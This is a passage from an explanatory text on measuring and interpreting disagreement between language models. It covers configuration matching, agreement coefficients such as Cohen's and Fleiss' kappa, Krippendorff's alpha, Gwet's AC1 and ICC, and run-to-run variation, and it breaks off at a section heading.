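# Measuring and interpreting disagreement between language models on identical questions

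## What counts as two models disagreeing

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as Claude, Gemini or the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Two models disagree when they answer the same question differently. Researchers measure this disagreement to find mistakes and gaps in the rules that developers write for their models, and sometimes to learn whether models from different companies have different values.

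In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared language models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions across 14 academic fields, scored against an answer key. Pairs of models with similar scores chose different answers on 16 to 66% of the questions. Those models date from around 2024, so the range may not hold for newer ones.

A percentage of that kind counts differences without sorting them. Suppose that four invented models, A to D, answer five questions:

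| Question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stone falls from rest for 3 seconds. How far does it fall? (g = 10 m/s², no air) | 45 m | 45 m | 90 m | 90 m |
| How many people live in Paris? | About 2 million | About 11 million | About 2 million | About 11 million |
| Write a message telling my boss I was ill yesterday. I was at the beach. | Writes it | Declines | Declines | Writes it |
| My friend cheated in an exam and told me in confidence. Should I report it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
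| What is the best novel ever written? | *Middlemarch* | *Anna Karenina* | *Middlemarch* | *Anna Karenina* |

In every row, the models split two against two. In the first, the distance is ½gt², or 45 metres, and C and D are wrong because they left out the half. In the second, all four models may be right, because about 2 million people live inside the city limits and about 11 million in the whole built-up area, and the question doesn't specify which it means. The third split may reflect a gap in the developer's rules. A developer may want its models to help users and also to avoid helping people deceive others, but may never have written down which comes first when the lie is small. In the fourth, all four models may have understood the case, with A and B giving more weight to fairness and C and D to keeping a confidence. The fifth row may show no difference between the models, because A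 might answer *Anna Karenina* if asked again.

The disagreement rate of two models is the share of items (questions or cases put to every model) on which they give different answers. A and B differ on three of the five items (Paris, the message to the boss and the novel), so their rate is 60%. A and C also have a rate of 60%, but their differences include a wrong answer in physics.

### Where an answer comes from

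Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Later training teaches it to answer questions, largely by rewarding replies that people or other models have rated well. Much of this later training draws on a model specification, or spec, which is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. Some developers call it a constitution. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, describe how the principles in these documents shape the rewards. Companies use different texts, ratings and rules, so two models may answer the same question differently for many reasons.

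When it answers, a model works from its prompt, which is all the text in front of it: the user's question, any earlier conversation, and usually a system prompt, meaning instructions that the company running the service places ahead of the user's message. The model computes a score z for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, then repeats the process for the token after that. This drawing is called sampling, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours the front-runner:

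p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all candidate tokens j.

Suppose that at temperature T = 1, model A has a 60% chance of starting its answer with *Middlemarch* and a 40% chance of starting with *Anna Karenina*. Two runs (independent calls with the same input) will name different novels 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. Lowering T to 0.5 changes the chances to 69% and 31%, and the runs still differ 43% of the time. At T = 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, so both runs should name the same novel.

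Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make a model give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that one Qwen3 model produced 80 different texts when asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because a server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the group, which changes with traffic, affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were the same.

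The natural comparison for a model's agreement with another model is its agreement with itself. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports agreement above a baseline over 90 documents. GPT-5.4 scored +0.272 against its own second answer to the same prompt and +0.203, about three quarters as much, against Claude Opus 5.

### The identical question

Two models receive an identical question when the text matches character for character and the system prompt, available tools (such as web search) and settings (such as temperature and maximum answer length) are also the same. Researchers can come fairly close to this through an API, which lets one program call another, but it is harder in consumer chat apps. Claude's apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company updates it periodically without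 applying the updates to the API. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much results differ between the API and the chat site. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, five times each way, with memory switched off and the API and chat prompts submitted within seconds of each other. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. Repeated runs matched each other slightly more often through the API (96.9%) than in chat (94.8%). The largest gap for GPT-5.4 Thinking was 19 points, on a benchmark of pronoun puzzles called WinoGrande. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku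 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but the two scored almost the same in chat.

To test whether hidden instructions explained the gap, Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of the chat system prompts to their API calls. Repeatability fell to about the level of the chat sites, but the average absolute accuracy gap only went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date. The researchers also could not confirm that a chat site and the API were running the same version of a model, so some of the gap may be a difference between versions. They could not switch off web search for Gemini either, so they added a sentence asking the model not to use it, which meant the text was no longer identical.

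Versions also change over time. Some API names carry a date, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, while a name like gpt-5.3-chat-latest can point to a different model next month. Reasoning effort, the amount of working a model does before it answers, is also hard to match across models. It is set with a word (low, medium or high) for GPT-5.4 and a number of tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. Temperature sometimes cannot be set at all. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, had a related problem with six models from six companies. Several providers counted hidden reasoning against the length limit, so the same limit cut some models off mid-answer, and Jalal-Kamali had to raise it and judge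 the responses again.

A study therefore compares configurations, each made up of a model and its version, prompt, reasoning setting and sampling settings. The configuration can affect the answers even when the model is nominally the same. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 198 questions about social bias to GPT-5.3 Instant, with web search off. Two API runs gave different answers 8.9% of the time and two chat runs 10.0%, but an API run and a chat run differed 13.0% of the time. A study that used one company's model through an API and another's through a chat app could easily mistake the extra disagreement for a difference between the models.

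### Four levels of an answer

Even when two models get the same question, whether their answers differ depends on which part of the answers one compares. Suppose someone who promised to keep a friend's cheating secret asks whether to report it. Model A replies, "Yes, report it. Cheating is unfair to everyone who studied." Model B replies, "Probably yes, though talk to your friend first. Staying silent would make you part of the lie." Both answers have the same final label, yes, but they differ in the strength of the stance, the reason given (fairness in A, honesty in B), and almost all of the wording. Model C might share A's reason and still reach the opposite label, if it agrees that cheating is unfair but holds that the promise must still be kept.

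Final labels are mostly easy to compare on multiple-choice questions, but with free text someone first has to decide what the labels are. On 100 requests for help with something mildly questionable, Jalal-Kamali found that Llama 3.3 70B rejected the framing of 77 and helped while voicing a concern on 17, while Qwen3.7-Max did so on 25 and 68 respectively. Counting every reply that raised a concern puts the two models one point apart, at 94 and 93, but counting only those that rejected the framing puts them 52 points apart. Some replies fit neither "yes" nor "no". For example, a model asked about Paris may ask whether the user means the city or the whole urban area, and OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification more readily than its predecessors did.

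Another language model commonly assigns the labels, and how far to trust this judge depends on the level. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 judged solutions to maths problems in eleven languages, and native speakers judged 179 of the same solutions. Their kappa, an agreement score where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.932 on whether the answer was correct, but 0.093 on whether a wrong solution had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Most of this low agreement came from the judge's instructions. When given the same wording as the people, the judge reached 0.636 with a second group of native speakers, close to the 0.659 between the two groups of people. The labels in the Llama and Qwen comparison also deserve some caution, because the six models that served as judges there reached a kappa of only 0.338 on the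 full set of labels.

A stance is a position on an item that a model keeps across logically equivalent ways of asking. A single reply is only weak evidence of a stance, because the order of the options or the wording may have influenced it. Zhang and colleagues scored the strength of a stance from 0, for a reply that opposes a value to the extreme, to 6, for one that favours it to the extreme. If the value is fairness, A's "report it" might score 6 and B's "probably yes" 4, a difference that a yes-or-no count would not record.

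Models can give the same verdict for quite different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts on 500 short moral cases from people and models, and for most cases also asked them to choose reasons from fixed lists. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed on 91% of verdicts. In the cases about duties and excuses, however, the overlap between the moral principles they cited was only 0.478 (the number of principles both models cited divided by the number either cited). Some of that drop is expected, because it is harder to match a whole set drawn from ten principles than one of two verdicts. But the models agreed only 77% of the time even when they had to pick a single main reason from four.

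One of those cases concerns a driver who says he need not pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas all the models marked it as morally wrong, which is a judgement about the theft. (These are the reasons a model states. Whether they produced the verdict is a separate matter.)

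The loosest definition of disagreement counts differences in wording. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark about safety, Encarnación and colleagues found that 39.1% of GPT-5.3 Instant's API replies consisted only of the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of its chat replies. This difference would not affect an accuracy score, but it would matter to a person who wanted to know why the option was right.

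### Four readings of a difference

When two answers differ at the level that matters, there are four possible explanations. One is measurement noise, meaning that the models have no lasting difference and the gap would have disappeared with another run, an equivalent wording or a better judge. Noise can be large. With web search on, three chat runs of GPT-5.3 Instant disagreed on 21% of the questions about social bias. The right response to noise is to measure again before trying to fix anything.

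A second possibility is error, where at least one model has failed to meet a standard that applies to both, as C and D did with the stone. The remedy is to establish the right answer, then correct the model or stop relying on it. The answer key needs checking too. Beesetty traced a cluster of apparent reasoning failures to maths problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations had lost a necessary clause, so the question no longer matched the key's answer.

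Models may also disagree because they fill a gap in different ways. Something is underspecified when it leaves open more than one acceptable answer. This can be true of a question (Paris), a spec (the message to the boss) or a training process, which may permit many different models that score equally well. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apply one written set of rules to real user conversations, which produced 191 disagreements. In a sample checked by hand, most were ambiguous cases in which each model cited a different provision of the rules. Both answers fit the text as it stands, so whoever wrote the question or the rules has to complete it.

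The last reading is that the models differ in values, meaning that their answers take the same considerations into account but consistently rank them differently. More facts or clearer wording will not settle that, so people have to decide which ranking they want, or whether they are content for models to vary.

These interpretations can all apply to a single item. Suppose that, over ten runs, model A writes the message to the boss six times and declines four times, which is mostly noise. C declines every time, but its explanation describes the message as a forged medical certificate, which is a misreading. B always declines and D always writes it, and the same spec contains a sentence supporting each choice. The gap in the spec allows them to differ, but their consistency suggests that they also weigh honesty and the user's wishes differently. Closing the gap might make B and D agree on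 this message, but they might still disagree on the next case the rules don't cover. It would not correct C's misreading. Separating these causes requires further tests, beginning with repeated runs and rewordings.

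## Agreement coefficients and the baselines they subtract

The disagreement rate depends heavily on which answers the models usually give. Suppose two models each decline 5% of requests at random. They will give the same answer about 90% of the time, because both nearly always help. Their disagreement rate of about 10% would look like close agreement, even though neither model's decision to help or decline depends on what was requested.

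Statisticians deal with this by subtracting the agreement that some baseline predicts. Most of the resulting coefficients have the same form:

coefficient = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, which is 1 minus the disagreement rate, and Pe is the agreement expected under the baseline. The coefficient is 1 when the models always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as the baseline predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate Pe. They were designed to measure whether two people classify the same patient or text in the same way, so the original papers use the term "raters", which here means models.

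### Coefficients for labels and scores

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, compares two models that choose among fixed labels. Its baseline takes each model's own habits as given and assumes that the two choose independently:

Pe = Σ pA(k) × pB(k), with the sum running over all labels k.

Here pA(k) is the share of items to which model A gives label k. Suppose A answers yes to 80 of 100 items, and B answers yes to 40, all among A's 80. They agree on 60 items (40 yes and 20 no). Pe is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.44) / 0.56 = 0.29.

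Fleiss' kappa works for any number of models. If r models answer item i, and r(i,k) of them choose label k, the agreement on that item is the share of pairs that match:

Σ r(i,k) × (r(i,k) − 1) / (r × (r − 1))

When six models split four to two, 7 of the 15 pairs match. Po is the average share of matching pairs over all items. The baseline pools all the models' answers, so Pe = Σ π(k)², where π(k) is label k's share of the pooled answers. Pooling lowers kappa when one model is stricter than another, because the difference in strictness counts as disagreement, whereas Cohen's baseline already adjusts for it. For A and B above, 60% of all answers are yes, so Pe is 0.52 and Fleiss' kappa is only 0.17.

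*Revisiting Northrop Frye's Four Myths Theory with Large Language Models* (Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado, 2026) applied Fleiss' kappa to six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The models judged 190 claims that a character fills a particular role in a story, such as that O'Brien is the inquisitor in *1984*. Pairs of models agreed 82.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% expected by chance, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.600.

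Both kappas treat every disagreement as equally serious, which wastes information when the answers have an order. Krippendorff's alpha works with distances instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average squared distance between answers to the same item. De is the average squared distance between any two answers in the data, whichever items they belong to. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011), Krippendorff gives a distance function for each kind of answer:

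- For unordered labels, the squared distance is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't.
- For interval scores, where each step is the same size, it is (c − k)² for scores c and k.
- For ordinal answers, which have an order but no fixed spacing, the distance between two ranks is the number of answers lying between them, plus half of the answers at each end. This number is then squared.

In Krippendorff's worked example, four people rated 12 items, and 7 of the 48 answers were missing. The raters used rank 1 nine times, rank 2 thirteen times and rank 3 ten times, so the distance from rank 1 to rank 3 is half of 9, plus 13, plus half of 10, or 22.5. Alpha uses all the available pairs of answers within each item and weights each item by its number of answers, so an item with three answers counts three quarters as much as an item with four. Items with only one answer are excluded. Alpha is 0.743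 when the data are treated as unordered labels, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as interval scores, because three quarters of the disagreements were between neighbouring values.

Missing answers need more care when the raters are models. If one model refuses the most contentious items and a researcher codes those refusals as missing, alpha leaves out some of the clearest differences between the models. When a refusal is a response to the question, it should have its own label.

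AC1 rests on a different idea of chance. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), Gwet assumes that a rater who knows the answer gives it, and otherwise guesses. Agreement by chance can then happen only on items where at least one rater guesses. With two labels, a guess matches the other rater's answer half the time. Gwet estimates the share of items that involve a guess as 4π(1 − π), where π is the pooled share of yes answers. Half of that is the baseline:

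Pe = 2π(1 − π), or, for q labels, Pe = Σ π(k) × (1 − π(k)) / (q − 1).

If nearly all the answers are yes, the formula implies that there was little guessing, and AC1 subtracts little.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It is the share of the total spread in scores that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + model variance + residual variance)

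Model variance reflects one model scoring higher than another throughout, and residual variance is everything left over. Suppose that A scores three items 2, 4 and 6, and B scores them 3, 5 and 7. The item variance is 4, the model variance is 0.5 and nothing is left over, so the ICC is 4 / 4.5 = 0.89. Some researchers use a "consistency" version that omits the model variance, which would give 1 here, so a paper has to state which version it used. (Generalizability theory extends the same division to prompts and runs.)

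*LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) reports several of these coefficients for one set of answers. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview read 6,858 quotes from 210 articles in cognitive science. They rated how far each quote treated a family of mathematical models as a description of what the brain really does, both on a scale from 0 to 100 and in seven ordered bands. Pairs of models chose the same band 78.4% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.58, ordinal alpha was 0.76 and the ICC was 0.80. Kappa is the lowest because it counts any difference in band as full disagreement, including the 10% of comparisons that were only one band apart.

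### The base-rate paradox

Suppose that two models answer two sets of 100 yes/no items, and agree on 90 items in each set.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 90 | 45 |
| Both no | 0 | 45 |
| Split (half each way) | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each model answers yes 95 times, so kappa's baseline is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. This is slightly higher than the observed agreement of 0.90, so kappa is −0.005 / 0.095 = −0.05. AC1's baseline is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is 0.805 / 0.905 = 0.89. In the second set, both baselines are 0.50 and both coefficients are 0.80. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha match Cohen's kappa to two decimals in both sets.

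The three figures for the first set measure different things. Raw agreement is how often a user would get the same answer after switching models. Kappa measures whether the models single out the same items, and here they don't, because no item gets a no from both. Fleiss' kappa and alpha measure much the same thing, but a difference in strictness between the models also lowers them. AC1 excludes the agreements that involve a guess and estimates the share of the remaining items on which the models agree, so its accuracy depends on Gwet's account of guessing.

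Statisticians have argued for decades about which baseline is right. Gwet objects that kappa depends on the mix of items. Suppose two models each get 95% of items right, whether the right answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. They agree on 90.5% of items, however many of the right answers are yes. But by Gwet's formula, kappa is 0.81 if half of the right answers are yes, 0.45 if 95% are and 0.14 if 99% are. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends an alternative such as AC1 once one outcome accounts for more than 60% of items. That threshold seems too low in this example, where kappa at 60% is still 0.80.

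Gwet also tested the coefficients on simulated raters. With 95% of cases positive and each rater guessing 5% of the time, kappa came out 32 to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it. But the simulated raters behaved as AC1 assumes, choosing yes or no with equal probability when they guessed and otherwise always being right. A language model may instead favour one answer. Two models that ignored the items and answered yes at random 95% of the time would have an expected AC1 of 0.895, slightly above the 0.890 of the first set. A high AC1 on a lopsided set can therefore come from a shared habit of answering yes, without any shared judgement of the items. Kappa can't show whether this has happened either when there are hardly any no answers to compare, so a researcher needs more items where no is a plausible answer rather than a different formula.

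Other baselines are possible. The G-index sets Pe at 1/q, as if every label were equally likely, and gives 0.80 for both sets above. Kucuk and colleagues shuffled each model's band labels among the quotes 200 times to see how much agreement would remain if the labels had no connection to the quotes. Alpha and the ICC both averaged 0.000. On questions with an answer key, the CAPA measure subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce. A study of which sentences models highlight may need a baseline that allows for position in the document. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposed alpha as the standard, partly because so many rival coefficients confused researchers. A common standard would help readers compare studies, but alpha's baseline still wouldn't be right for every question.

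*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, November 2025) contains a real example of the paradox. Three models labeled thousands of answers from medical chatbots. One label recorded whether the answer suggested managing the problem at home, and another whether it suggested a test, a specialist or a similar resource. Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B and OLMo-2-13B agreed 97.58% of the time on the resource label and 31.08% of the time on the home label, yet kappa was 0.000 for both.

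Kappa is zero whenever one model gives every item the same label. If Llama always answers no, its observed and expected agreement with OLMo both equal OLMo's share of no answers. Llama answered yes to nearly everything on the home label, and all three models answered no to nearly everything on the resource label. If Llama's labels had never varied, kappa would be zero for both labels, but AC1 would be about 0.98 for the resource label and −0.26 for the home label, which would at least distinguish near-total agreement from frequent conflict. Liu and colleagues conclude from the low kappas that the models do not agree on which answers deserve a yes for resources, but a more cautious reading for Llama and OLMo is that the data contain too few yes answers to tell. The average kappa across all comparisons was 0.118, but these were small open models, already old at the time, so the figure is no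 guide to the leading models of late 2026.

### Verbal thresholds and the choice of items

Many papers describe a coefficient in words. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but recommended the scale as a guideline. Soares de Lima and colleagues described their 0.600 as substantial, although it is moderate on this scale. Liu and colleagues took 0.60 as the minimum for strong agreement and added that many texts set it at 0.80.

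The verbal label for agreement can also change with the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 (moderate) and an AC1 of 0.757 (substantial) on the same patients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1.

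A deeper problem with a fixed threshold is that the coefficient depends on the items as well as the models. In the ICC example above, B scored every item one point higher than A, and the ICC was 0.89. Suppose the researcher keeps only items of similar difficulty, which A scores 4, 4.5 and 5 and B scores 5, 5.5 and 6. The gap is still exactly one point, but the item variance falls from 4 to 0.25, so the ICC falls to 0.33 and the label changes from "almost perfect" to "fair".

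The same effect may explain much of the drop in ICC that Kucuk and colleagues found between groups of quotes. The ICC was 0.83 for the 5,911 quotes in the two most common bands, whose centres lie 62 points apart on the 100-point scale, but 0.14 for the 859 in the three middle bands, whose centres span only 28 points. It was highest, at 0.94, for the 88 quotes in the two extreme bands, whose centres are 90 points apart. The ICC therefore rises with the spread of the items, as it would even if the models' scores were equally far apart in every band. Kucuk and colleagues attribute the drop to hedged and ambiguous passages, which is also plausible. Comparing the average gap in points between the models' scores would show whether they differ more on hedged passages.

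Prompt instructions can also raise a coefficient. An earlier version of Kucuk and colleagues' prompt scored higher than the final one on a combination of ICC and alpha (0.81 against 0.76 on test quotes), but 99% of the models' scores with it sat at the exact middle of a band. The models therefore agreed partly because they left most of the scale unused. Some early prompts also named a default band and gave the rough frequency of each band, which steered all three models towards the same answers. The researchers removed both hints, and the combined score fell by about 0.04.

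### Answers that are not labels

One way to compare free-text answers is to collect several answers to an item, sort those with the same meaning into clusters (often with the help of another model) and calculate the entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c.

The entropy H is 0 bits when all the answers mean the same, and 1 bit when they divide evenly between two meanings. If six of ten answers put the population of Paris at about 2 million and four put it at about 11 million, H is 0.97 bits, however the answers are worded. H depends on how the answers are sorted into clusters, since an answer that gives both figures could go into either cluster or a third. It also ignores which model gave which answer. If model A always gives 2 million and model B always gives 11 million, the pooled entropy is 1 bit, the same as when each model gives each figure half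 the time.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, distinguishes these two situations. It compares the probabilities with which two models give each answer, written P and Q, with their average M:

JSD = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

The JSD is 1 bit when A and B never give the same figure and 0 when each gives both figures equally often. Suppose instead that A names *Middlemarch* as the best novel in 60% of runs and *Anna Karenina* in 40%, while B names them in 20% and 80%. The average is 40% and 60%. H(M) and H(P) are both 0.971 and H(Q) is 0.722, so the JSD is 0.971 − 0.846, or about 0.12 bits. One run of A and one run of B would name different novels 56% of the time, only 8 percentage points more than the 48% for two runs of A.

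To estimate a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a researcher needs many runs of each model on every item. With only ten runs each, two batches from the same unchanged model would show a divergence of roughly 0.04 bits on average, because the batches rarely match exactly. The researcher also has to compute JSD for each item before averaging, because two models that each answer yes to half of the items have the same overall distribution even if they disagree on every item. JSD also treats all answers as equally far apart, so "probably yes" is as different from "yes" as "no" is.

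Embedding distance avoids clusters altogether. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u and v:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Comparing embeddings takes little compute and works on answers of any length, but answers with similar content can disagree. "You should report your friend" and "You should not report your friend" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be closer together than those of a short yes and a long, sympathetic yes. Liu and colleagues used embeddings to remove answers that were too similar to others in the same group, with a cutoff of 0.7. Such a filter could discard an answer that differs from another only in whether the patient should see a doctor.

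Alpha can take any distance, and the software in *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) lets users supply their own. With embedding distances, however, the baseline disagreement, De, would be too high. It would come largely from pairs of answers to different questions, which are far apart because they are about different subjects. Two models could take opposite positions on every question and still get a high alpha because their answers to each question are about the same subject.

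A rubric, such as Zhang and colleagues' scale from 0 to 6, scores free-text replies by the position they take. The standard deviation of the models' scores on an item measures their disagreement in points and doesn't require choosing a baseline. But it can't distinguish one outlier from an even split, which call for different follow-up. The standard deviation is 1.5 if nine of ten models score 0 and one scores 5, and also if five score 1 and five score 4. Scores near the ends of the scale also have less room to vary, errors by the judge add to the spread, and two replies with the same score may give incompatible reasons.

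### How precise a coefficient is

A coefficient calculated from 100 items would have been different with another 100, and the bootstrap estimates by how much. A program draws 100 items at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, recalculates the coefficient, and does this many times. The range of the middle 95% of results is an approximate confidence interval. If the items come in groups, the program should draw whole groups, because related items tend to produce related answers. Kucuk and colleagues drew articles instead of quotes and got intervals of 0.78 to 0.82 for the ICC and 0.74 to 0.79 for alpha. The standard formula that software packages offer for the uncertainty of Fleiss' kappa is not valid for confidence intervals, according to *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*.

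The bootstrap resamples only the observed items, so it can't produce a kind of outcome that is missing from the sample. In the first set of the base-rate example, both models never answered no on the same item, so every resample gives a kappa of zero or slightly less, and the interval is misleadingly narrow. If both models had answered no on just one of the 90 items where both answered yes, kappa would have been 0.11. With five such items, it would have been 0.44.

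Resampling items measures how much the results for the tested models depend on the choice of items. A claim about language models in general must also account for the choice of models. Six models form 15 pairs, but each model belongs to five of them, so one unusual model affects a third of the coefficients. Treating the pairs as 15 independent observations therefore makes the result look more certain than it is. The program should instead resample the models with replacement, leaving out any pair made up of a model and its own copy, or recompute the result with each model left out in turn.

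*Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (Gwet, 2008) shows how much the choice of raters can matter, using nine psychologists who each classified 40 images. AC1 was 0.63 for all nine, 0.69 without one of them, and 0.60 without another. Accounting only for the choice of images gave a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.72, and also accounting for the choice of psychologists widened it to 0.48 to 0.78. Only the narrower interval excludes 0.50. For language models, even the wider kind of interval is optimistic because it assumes that the raters are a random sample. Researchers usually choose well-known models, and several may come from one company or share training data. With three models, it is more honest to limit the claim to those three.

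### What to report beside a coefficient

The most useful addition is a table for each pair of models that counts how often both said yes, both said no, and split each way. From it, a reader can calculate the raw agreement, how often each model says yes, and any other coefficient for labels. For more than two models, a study should also publish every model's answer to every item. Such data would help readers check the study by Soares de Lima and colleagues, who report 113 unanimous verdicts, 46 with a majority of four or five models, and 11 even splits. Six yes-or-no verdicts can only divide in these ways, yet the counts add up to 170 of the 190 claims.

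A reader also needs the exact name of the coefficient (including the version of the ICC and the distance used for alpha) and how the researchers chose the items and coded refusals. The study should report whether the interval comes from resampling items, groups of items or models. It should give the range with any average over pairs of models, since Liu and colleagues' average of 0.118 includes a kappa of 0.480 between OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B on the home label. It should also give each model's agreement with itself over repeated runs.

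Finally, the coefficient should match the unit the conclusion is about. When Kucuk and colleagues estimated a typical score for each article, the correlation between any two models was at least 0.96, well above the alpha of 0.76 for single quotes. Someone ranking articles can rely on the correlation, but the alpha is the relevant figure for classifying a particular quote. The correlation also ignores constant differences in strictness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored quotes 4.56 points lower than GPT-5.1 on average, which doesn't affect a ranking by either model but would matter to anyone who mixed scores from both.

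## Differences produced by resampling, wording and answer format

An agreement coefficient counts every difference between two answers, including those that would have appeared if one model had answered twice. Disagreement between two models can therefore be attributed to the models only if it exceeds the disagreement between repeated answers from each one.

Suppose that model A answers yes to a question in 50% of runs and model B in 90%. One run of A and one run of B will differ 50% of the time. But two runs of A will also differ 50% of the time, so a researcher who requires disagreement between models to exceed each model's disagreement with itself would dismiss the difference, although the models are 40 percentage points apart. It is better to subtract the average of the two models' rates of disagreement with themselves. Two runs of B differ 18% of the time, so the average is 34% and the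 excess is 16 points. If two models answer yes with probabilities p and q, the excess is (p − q)², which is 0.4² in this example and zero only when both models answer yes equally often.

The comparison of a model with itself has to include reworded questions as well as reruns, because a model may give the same answer ten times to one wording and the opposite answer ten times to another that means the same thing.

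### Running the same prompt again

How much a model varies from run to run depends on the question. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports ten runs on each of 270 questions about computer security and privacy. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of them consistently, Claude 4.7 92.2% and Qwen 3 89.6%. The ten answers counted as consistent if they supported each other more than they conflicted, which is a fairly lenient standard. Two highly rated Claude answers disagreed on whether HTTPS, the secure connection websites use, guarantees only encryption or also that the site's domain is genuine.

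Models vary much more on contested decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They expanded the scenarios into 9,514 prompts and ran each prompt five times at temperature 1. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose among five options that ranged from no escalation to using a nuclear weapon. All five runs matched on only 43% of these prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 24% of them, a model picked a nuclear option (a threat or actual use) in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options before every run, so these figures combine variation from sampling with any effect of option order. Order sometimes had a large effect, as in the arms control scenarios, where Llama 4 Maverick chose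 the second of two options 65% of the time.

Models that vary this much can still differ from each other. For each pair of models, Jensen and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers to each scenario between the two models 10,000 times and checked whether the real difference was larger than the shuffled ones. This applies the rule directly, because shuffled answers differ only through the models' own variation. The real difference was larger for 27 of the 28 pairs in escalation, but for only 10 in arms control, 5 in non-proliferation (whether to intervene against another state's nuclear programme) and none in proliferation, where nearly every answer was against building a weapon.

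The test shows that the models differ across many scenarios, but not that any single answer is reliable. DeepSeek was among the models that chose nuclear options most often, but 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts where it chose something else in other runs.

Agreement between repeated runs needs to be measured separately for each model, because it can differ between models even at the same settings. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict survey answers from respondent profiles, ten times per profile at temperature 0.2. On one survey question, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.970 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.600 for GPT-5.4-mini.

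### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

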